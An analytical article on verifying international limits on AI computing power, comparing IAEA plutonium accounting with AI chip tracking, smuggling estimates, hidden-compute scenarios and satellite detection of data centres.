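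Electricity use does not have this weakness, because automated factories and data centres need power even if they need no lighting. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly trusted electricity use, rail freight and bank lending more than his own province's GDP figures. But electricity use per dollar of output also changes with the mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction, machinery and metals together rise from 6% of output to 43%. If these industries used twice as much electricity per dollar as the rest, the economy's use per dollar would rise by 35%. An analyst who applied the old figure would be unable to explain about a quarter of all electricity use, even if nobody was hiding anything. She could correct for the new mix using official figures for each industry, but she would have to trust the government whose figures she was trying to check.

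## Counting material: nuclear plants and AI chips

An analyst who distrusts a country's output figures can try to count the dangerous material instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done this with plutonium for decades. Its inspectors face much the same difficulty as the analyst who looked for a 3 GW load in a growing electricity total, because a bomb needs the same few kilograms of plutonium however much the plants handle.

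*Material accounting* means comparing what a plant received with what inspectors can locate, and investigating the difference. Over some period, usually a year,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Fuel at a power reactor comes in sealed assemblies, so inspectors can count them, and the difference between the records and the count should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so its operators have to measure a liquid and later a powder. Some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error, so the difference between the records and the measurements is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything.

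The IAEA's *significant quantity* of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly what someone would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses while making it. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the material unaccounted for has a standard error of 1% of that, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when more than 132 kg (1.645 standard errors) seems to be missing. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 132 kg above that threshold, or about 263 kg in total, which is 3.3 standard errors and 33 significant quantities.

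If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be 6%, barely more than if nobody had taken any. To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, inspectors would have to cut the error to 0.03% of throughput. With a 1% error, they could do it only at a plant that handled about 243 kg a year or less.

Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990) that material accounting could not meet the IAEA's own detection goal at large commercial plants. Japan was then preparing to build such a plant at Rokkasho.

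### Watching the plant as well as the balance

Supporters of safeguards accept the arithmetic but reply that inspectors can draw up a balance every month instead of once a year. In a month the plant handles only 667 kg, so the error is 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 22 kg. Weekly balances would lower the detectable loss to 5 kg, which meets the goal. But these figures include only the error in measuring what flows through the plant. If its tanks and pipes hold 500 kg, and inspectors can measure that stock to within 1% at the start and end of each week, the detectable loss rises to 24 kg.

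Frequent balances help less against someone who takes a little at a time. Eight kilograms spread over a year is 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly error. If the errors in different months are independent, they partly cancel, and a year of monthly balances could reveal a loss as small as 76 kg. The smallest detectable loss is still 263 kg if the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, because they then do not cancel.

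Inspectors can also monitor the process by continuously recording the level and density of the liquid in each tank. Plutonium solution that left one tank without arriving in another would need an explanation. And they can use containment and surveillance, which means putting seals, cameras and radiation detectors on the routes by which plutonium could leave. A detector at a door works just as well when the plant's throughput rises, so this method copes with growth better than a material balance does. However, its chance of working is hard to calculate, because a thief may find a route that the designers overlooked.

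An accident at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, showed that people can also ignore warnings from their instruments. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that a pipe there may have started to leak in July 2004. By April 2005, about 83,000 litres of acid containing some 160 kg of plutonium had collected in a sealed concrete cell. Instruments had shown signs of a leak, but staff did not act on them until a discrepancy in the accounts led them to inspect the cell with a camera. The containment kept the plutonium inside the building, but detecting the leak of 20 significant quantities took up to nine months, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

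Rokkasho combines all these methods. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities planned its safeguards during construction, and the site has a joint laboratory for analysing samples, monitors on the tanks and unattended measuring instruments. Construction began in 1993, but the plant has yet to operate commercially. In August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. Rokkasho's safeguards therefore have not been tested at full throughput, where Miller expected accounting to fail.

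### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to account for because they are separate items, like a reactor's fuel assemblies, and inspectors can check them by sampling. Suppose a country secretly removes 10,000 chips from declared data centres whose records list 20 million. If inspectors check about 6,000 entries at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the list grows to 200 million and 10,000 chips are still missing, they have to check about 60,000 entries, which is ten times as many but still only 0.03% of the list.

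Sampling can only reveal the loss of chips on the list. To estimate how many might be missing from it, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

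Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is probably too high, because if the missing chips belong to many small owners, no one could put them all in one place. The data alone support only the 4.5 million figure, and the lower one depends on a judgment about what further tracing would achieve.

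Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the stock, although it had searched only for large sites. A company could therefore be recorded as owning 100,000 chips and keep some of them at an undeclared site.

The count can also depend heavily on the unit. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total of about 20 million in H100-equivalents. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips China bought legally or made itself amount to only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but the models it lists add up to about 4.4 million chips. The two sources therefore roughly agree on the number of chips in China, and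 the gap between 4.6 million and 1.4 million is mostly because those chips are weaker than H100s.

By ChinaTalk's figures, Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export rules for China, equals 0.15 of an H100, while its newer B200 equals about 2.5. Ten thousand missing chips could be 1,500 or 25,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the model. The conversion can also mislead because it uses a chip's peak speed. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth.

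Chips also differ from plutonium in that people can use them from far away, so an inspector could find every chip where the records place it and still not know who was using it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than China obtained from any single one of its other sources, which are legal purchases, domestic production and smuggling. The four major American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

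### What smuggling reveals about the records

US export controls provide a test of chip accounting. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so any that get there have got past licensing and customer checks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of the computing power in China.

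Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s, were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to include smuggling that nobody noticed. This method gives a median of 530,000.

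The scaling depends mostly on Epoch AI's guess that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a note gives 10% to 60%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a 25% detection rate implies a total of 600,000. A 10% rate implies 1.5 million, and an 80% rate implies fewer than 200,000.

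Epoch AI's other method starts inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal and sellers have to advertise. It multiplies the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, since vendors probably handle only about 82% of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 chips. Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion cases because some of them include specific quantities from indictments.

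The two methods agree well but are not fully independent, because some cases appear in both and the vendor model builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets that separately found evidence of large-scale smuggling, with tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents (range 193,500 to 1.35 million), but it also takes its 2024 figure from CNAS.

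All these estimates also depend on a few large cases. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the news came out. Because one indictment can change the estimate by 30%, this kind of accounting cannot yet rule out a hidden stock of a few hundred thousand chips.

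The other large case works much like a plutonium balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. As with plutonium, the difference does not show where the missing items went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

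These cases also show where chip records tend to fail. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that US rules require exporters to trace the final user, but enforcement is patchy among resellers and distributors. Checks at the point of sale can fail too. One $120 million order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the buyer had installed the servers properly, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

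Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This raises the detection rate but does little to shorten the detection delay. In the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the government's hold on shipments to the front company and the public indictment. Investigators who reconstruct a diversion a year later can punish the smugglers, but the chips may have been training models all that time.

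### A constant percentage of a growing stock

If 1 million chips in a stock of 20 million are unaccounted for, or 5%, the same percentage of a stock of 200 million would be 10 million chips, half as many as exist now. A measurement error that grows with the total causes the same problem. With chips, however, the percentage need not stay constant, because inspectors can keep better records of new chips than of old ones.

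| How well inspectors track the next 180 million chips | Missing from a stock of 20 million | Missing from a stock of 200 million | Share of the larger stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| As badly as the first 20 million | 1 million | 10 million | 5% |
| They lose 1% of new chips | 1 million | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| They lose none | 1 million | 1 million | 0.5% |

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is technically feasible today because so few firms can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow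 each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at any plant that refused to allow this. At present, a factory able to make frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This matters for the chips that China makes itself, which ChinaTalk, relying largely on company reports, estimates at about 900,000 H100-equivalents. An American inspector would need access to the factories' production records and a way to confirm that they were complete.

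Fast growth also complicates the count by putting a larger share of the stock in transit. If chips take three months to reach a data centre and start working, and the stock grows 3% a year, about 0.7% of all chips are in transit. That share rises to 6% at 30% growth, and to 16% if the stock doubles every year. Records that showed only factory output and installed chips would therefore have a large gap even if no chips were diverted, and a diversion of 1% could go unnoticed. Inspectors could close the gap by tracking shipments, but they would have to do it within weeks.

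As the stock of chips grows, inspectors must also verify a larger percentage of it to rule out the same amount of hidden computing power, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors. To rule out a million hidden chips, they must account for 95% of a stock of 20 million, but 99.5% of a stock of 200 million. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% of a stock of 200 million would be two million chips.

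### What a government could hide

A government preparing to cheat on a treaty would have more resources than smugglers do. The AI Futures Project made an estimate for China in a supplement to Plan A, the slowdown scenario that Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on the project's post about further work, is that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (with 80% confidence) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

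The estimate assumes that China starts the diversion a year before the agreement and carries it out competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the median at roughly 0.5%. Its author thinks the United States could probably hide a similar share, though the team has analysed this less closely. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of about 300 million. With that stock, the range is 300,000 to 4.2 million.

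Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved 3% of the world's stock of AI chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents. They did so under weaker controls than Plan A's, and they left enough evidence for several indictments. Those chips would also be only 0.2% of a stock of 300 million, and fewer of them would still work by then. But the estimate does suggest that the result depends heavily on competent enforcement. If controls under an agreement leaked as badly as export controls have, the hidden stock could be 9 million H100-equivalents.

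The AI Futures Project argues that a small share of computing power confers little advantage because AI research depends so heavily on it. Its best guess is that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, progress would be six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with a range of 3.5 to eight times. If the same relationship held for another factor of ten, a project with 1% of the leader's computing power would need 36 years to do what the leader did in one, or 12 to 64 years using the ends of the range. The AI Futures Project does not extend its estimate this far, but the calculation shows why Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

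A covert project could also use other people's discoveries. Under the most open version of Plan A, companies would publish nearly all their training methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of all progress would then leak to covert projects in a usable form, compared with 24% if only selected auditors and researchers saw the methods and 7% if governments tried hard to keep them secret. To limit the damage, Plan A has declared projects advance mainly by adding computing power, because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas. This enlarges the total stock of chips, so hidden chips make up a smaller share of it, but inspectors must also verify a higher percentage of the stock.

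The reader who quoted the supplement objects that the absolute amount may be what matters. He estimates that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform at least as many calculations per second as 1.5 million human brains, which he thinks might be enough to develop superintelligence in secret. His estimate assumes one petaFLOP per second for a brain, which is speculative, and nobody knows how to turn that much computing into that many minds. But even the plan's supporters do not think a small share is harmless. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at around 20%. It rates a breakdown of the agreement as the greater risk, citing a colleague's estimate of about even odds that the agreement will collapse or seriously degrade within ten years.

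### Robots and other machines

Chip accounting depends on having few producers, items that can be counted individually, and records that trace each item to its user. It also needs a common unit, and H100-equivalents are a tolerable one. Robots can be counted individually too, and their makers could give each one a serial number and register its buyer. But the AI Futures Project notes that robots have no natural measure of performance that governments could cap. A welding arm, a warehouse cart and a humanoid do different jobs, so an inspector who counted all three would learn little about what their owner could build.

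Robots also come from more firms than advanced chips do, and a country could design new models that avoid whatever parts inspectors were counting. Counting precision reducers, which Denain and Rivière identify as the scarcest component of humanoids, might work for a few years. After that, a robot boom would bring new reducer factories into production, and some might be secret, since making gears is far easier than printing the finest circuits.

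The biggest difference is that robots might build more robots. Suppose 10,000 chips and 10,000 robots are missing from the records. If no secret factory can make chips, there will be at most 10,000 hidden chips five years later. If the hidden robots can double their number every year, there will be 320,000 of them. If the declared stock also doubled every year, the hidden robots' share of the world total would stay the same, even if inspectors tracked every new declared robot perfectly. A single count at the start of an agreement could therefore be enough for chips but not for robots that reproduce.

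The hidden robots would still need metal, motors, electricity and chips to control them. The chip accounts would also limit the number of hidden robots if controlling them required advanced AI chips, but that seems doubtful for simple factory work, which cheaper processors may be able to handle. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such general-purpose chips out of their analysis, so a system like the one they describe might never count them.

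Ordinary machinery would be even harder to count. Machine tools can last for decades and change hands several times, many countries make them, and the same lathe can cut parts for tractors or missiles. Inspectors would have no complete list to start from, and they could record new machines as they left the factory in only a few places. Steel, cement and fuel are measured in bulk, like dissolved plutonium, so the measurement errors would grow with the economy.

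## Finding sites directly during the data-centre boom

Robots and machine tools are hard to count, but their owners need buildings for them, and satellites can photograph the construction. An analyst can look for a *physical signature*, a visible or measurable feature that identifies a kind of facility whatever the size of the economy. A computing centre that uses 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat, whether the country's economy grows 3% or 30% a year. The data-centre boom is the closest current test of this approach, because researchers are looking for particular sites while companies build many more of the same kind.

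### From cleared land to an estimate of power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation's researchers build a public database of large AI data centres. They usually learn the town or county from a news report, company announcement or social media post, then search satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a clearing there and matched its buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

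From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. Permits add details that the images lack. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit documents give the number and capacity of those generators. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI centres.

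The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site can use, since nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the researchers estimate power first because they can then work out computing capacity and cost from it. They count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then

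IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computers and their network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources in the building, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

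At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the computers can draw about 191 MW and the whole building about 230 MW.

Few estimates are that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4. The researchers adjusted the model to fit some of these reference values, so it may do worse on new sites. Misidentifying the equipment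 can also cause large errors. The researchers first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausible for its size, and later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Other evidence can reveal such mistakes. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI uses 147 MW.

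Estimating computing capacity adds more uncertainty because nobody can see the chips. Epoch AI usually infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. By Epoch AI's current figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 and 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 therefore has about 49% more computing capacity per megawatt. This ratio can also change a lot at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by late 2028 IT power there will grow by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 MW, while computing capacity grows about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who watched only the cooling towers would miss most of that increase in computing.

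### How much of the world's computing researchers have found

In November 2025 the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, and it now lists 96, with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The range is wide partly because both the sites' computing capacity and the world total are estimates.

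Coverage therefore tripled in a year when the total was also growing quickly. The five sites with the most computing now have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all 13 original sites had together. This is the best evidence that people can find data centres faster than companies build them, at least when the search starts from a small fraction of the total and looks for the largest sites first.

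The remaining sites will probably be harder to find. If the other 55% of computing capacity uses power as efficiently as the sites already in the database, it needs about 18 GW of IT power, six times the 3 GW hidden load in the earlier example. The sites in the database average 157 MW. If the others averaged 50 MW, there would be about 370 of them, and at 10 MW there would be more than 1,800. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

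Coverage also depends on how open a country is. Only three of 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were Chinese, although the chip estimates discussed earlier suggest that China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low count to the limits of open sources. A method that relies on news, permits and company statements to decide where to look will work worst in less open countries, where an arms-control inspector most needs it.

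With good commercial records, researchers can cover smaller sites too. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) combined several data sources and used satellite images to check 403 large American data centres averaging 40 MW of capacity. They estimate that these centres used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the year to April 2025, or 56% to 82% of the total for all such centres in the country, based on a benchmark they derived from International Energy Agency figures.

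The range of 68 to 99 TWh reflects uncertainty about how heavily operators use their equipment, which Guidi and colleagues put at 48% to 70% of capacity. The two ends differ by the equivalent of a constant load of about 3.5 GW. So even an analyst who had located all these sites could not find a hidden 3 GW load by subtracting their estimated use from a national total. She would have to find the hidden site or get meter readings from the known ones.

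### What images add to company announcements

Companies announce many of their sites, but not always accurately. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst compared public statements with photographs of two sites. One was a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site.

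On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The company had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026. An outsider who relied on its early announcements would have expected 100 MW of computing more than a year too early.

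The other site was xAI's original Colossus in Memphis, where the analyst identified substations, turbines and cooling units. Two of the three substations had known capacities. The third was about the same size as one planned for 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. The local utility's statements supported this. Epoch AI's cooling model gave 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

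Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 also exposed a breach of the rules at xAI's Memphis site, showing 35 temporary gas turbines when the site had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The analyst concludes that images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding unknown sites or monitoring what happens inside a finished one. Two well-documented sites are too few to show how often a search would succeed. The study is also not an independent check on Epoch AI, because the analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database.

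Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that construction lags behind plans elsewhere too. In November 2025 it expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total facility power by July 2026. Since total power is usually 20% to 50% above IT power, its current figures imply that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have passed 1 GW and Abilene probably has, but that Microsoft's Fayetteville site and Meta's Prometheus have not. An analyst who used planned capacity as her baseline would have set it too high, and could have missed a real outlier buildup because its capacity offset the shortfall from late projects.

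### Detection by size

Small sites are harder to find because they use ordinary cooling equipment. The table summarises how Koopmanschap and Barten describe data centres of three sizes.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Usual cooling | Where else the same equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
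| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

The only test they cite is Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of an image classifier, a program that judges whether a picture shows a data centre. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

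Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the test included. If the program detected all of 10 sites, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, whereas detecting all of 100 would imply a rate of at least 97%. Similarly, the program missed all four small sites, but its true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as 53%. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report a false alarm rate, so an analyst cannot tell how much work the program would save her.

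Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public data. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they consider very uncertain, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. According to Epoch AI, the world's leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, and Colossus 2 now has eleven times as many. After little more than two years of growth, a site as large as the mid-2024 leaders might go unnoticed. Whether a site of that size is still dangerous depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute, the question raised earlier.

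### Electricity records and connection queues

Computing centres use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could therefore look for large, steady loads in its records, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines are steady loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW, and the largest use up to 500 MW, so a 10 MW AI centre would be small by comparison.

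The agency has had trouble getting better data. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but it dropped the survey within weeks after a mining company and a trade group sued. Its figures on cooling towers in commercial buildings, cited earlier, come from a 2018 survey, and data that old would be of little use in a fast-growing economy.

Grid companies also have records of what developers want to build, because anyone who needs a large supply has to request a connection. These requests make a poor baseline because they can overstate what will be built. A developer who has not chosen a location may file requests in several places for one project, and a speculator without customers or finance may file one hoping to sell the place in the queue. If a developer asks four utilities for 500 MW each and then builds one site, the queues will contain 2 GW of requests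 for 0.5 GW of load.

The Texas queue had reached about 474 GW by August 2026. The whole state uses about 475 TWh a year, or 54 GW on average, according to figures that Guidi and colleagues cite. If every project in the queue went ahead and ran at full power, the state's electricity use would rise almost tenfold. The queue is also 24 times the total capacity of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database. The 22 Texan data centres that Guidi and colleagues checked together used an average of only about 0.5 GW in the year to April 2025, though the state had others and more have opened since.

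Forecasts leave out many of the doubtful requests, but they are still far higher than actual use. PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, forecast in 2025 that data centres would add about 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. The 180 sites in Virginia and Ohio that Guidi and colleagues studied, which are mostly in PJM's region, together used an average of about 3.4 GW. The figures are not directly comparable, since one is a future increase in peak demand from all data centres and the other is the average use of large ones in two states. But most of the load PJM was planning for clearly did not exist yet.

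National forecasts also vary widely. The Electric Power Research Institute expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At present US consumption, that range spans about 41 GW. An analyst comparing actual use with this forecast would have almost no chance of noticing an extra 3 GW.

Construction is a better baseline than requests because a developer who has cleared land and laid foundations has already spent substantial money. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if work has begun and completion looks likely. This limits its view to two or three years ahead but excludes most of the speculative projects that inflate a queue. The queue can still be useful as a list of names. A large site under construction that appears in no queue, permit file or company announcement deserves a closer look.

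### Whether physical signatures survive a boom

Direct search is useful because growth does not weaken the signal from an individual site. The hidden 3 GW load in the earlier example became almost undetectable in the national total as the country grew. But if the load consisted of 30 sites of 100 MW, each would still have ten times the capacity at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. Even if a search had only a 20% chance of finding each site, it would be almost certain to find at least one of the 30 if the outcomes were independent. They might not be, because a search that fails to recognise one site may also miss others of the same design. Amazon's standard buildings, for instance, have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

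Some signatures also show that a site is operating. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NO$_x$) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite detected pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. The satellite covers the contiguous United States hourly at a resolution of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. It measured emissions rising as the power plant started up and reaching levels far above what the permit implied. Heat may be another sign, because a data centre stays within a narrow temperature range all day, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across.

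Direct search can also give early warning. The sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. An analyst who noticed the cleared land would have at least a year before such a site reached that point. But if robots could build the same site in three months, she would need to examine new images every few weeks and decide quickly what they showed.

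However, a boom produces many more buildings that resemble the one she is looking for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Similarly, a gas plume shows that someone is burning fuel but not why. More lookalikes mean more false alarms, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

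Images also cannot show what a data centre is used for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a military system, and the building looks the same from above either way. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as a user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though the site's owner is well known and its power use is fairly certain. AI companies often rent computing from other firms under secret agreements.

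This objection is less serious if the search is for undeclared sites. Suppose a treaty required owners to register every data centre above 10 MW. The analyst could remove registered sites from her list and investigate only the unregistered ones. Her workload would then depend on how many ordinary factories looked like data centres and how promptly owners registered, rather than on the number of data centres. Inspectors would know where the registered sites were, but would still have to check what they were being used for.

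Images are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also recommends using them this way, and suggests that records from companies that supply data-centre equipment could help too. Without the right to inspect, an analyst who finds an unexplained building with large cooling towers may be unable to tell whether it contains AI chips.

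### Whether automated search can keep up

Automated search is easier because the area to be searched stays the same, even after economic output has quadrupled. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, or 22 million squares of 600 by 600 metres. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, which is enough to see land clearing and large buildings. Sharper images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering the whole area would cost at least $120 million. An analyst could use the free images to find new construction and buy sharper ones only where needed.

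Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can identify infrastructure in free images of this kind in *Infra-Bench CLS*. They collected 18,756 square images from seven continents, each centred on a known facility, and trained the models to identify the facility. They kept the training and test areas separate so that a model could not succeed by recognising a neighbourhood. The best F1 score for data centres was 77.6%, which a model would get if it recognised 77.6% of the real data centres and 77.6% of its "data centre" answers were right. For many kinds of power facility, the scores were only 27.5% to 46.2%.

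A real search would be harder, because every square in the test contained some known piece of infrastructure, so the models never had to reject a farm, a warehouse or an ordinary factory. If a model wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 22 million American squares, the analyst would have 22,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about two years. A government could manage that, but it couldn't realistically send inspectors to all 22,000 places.

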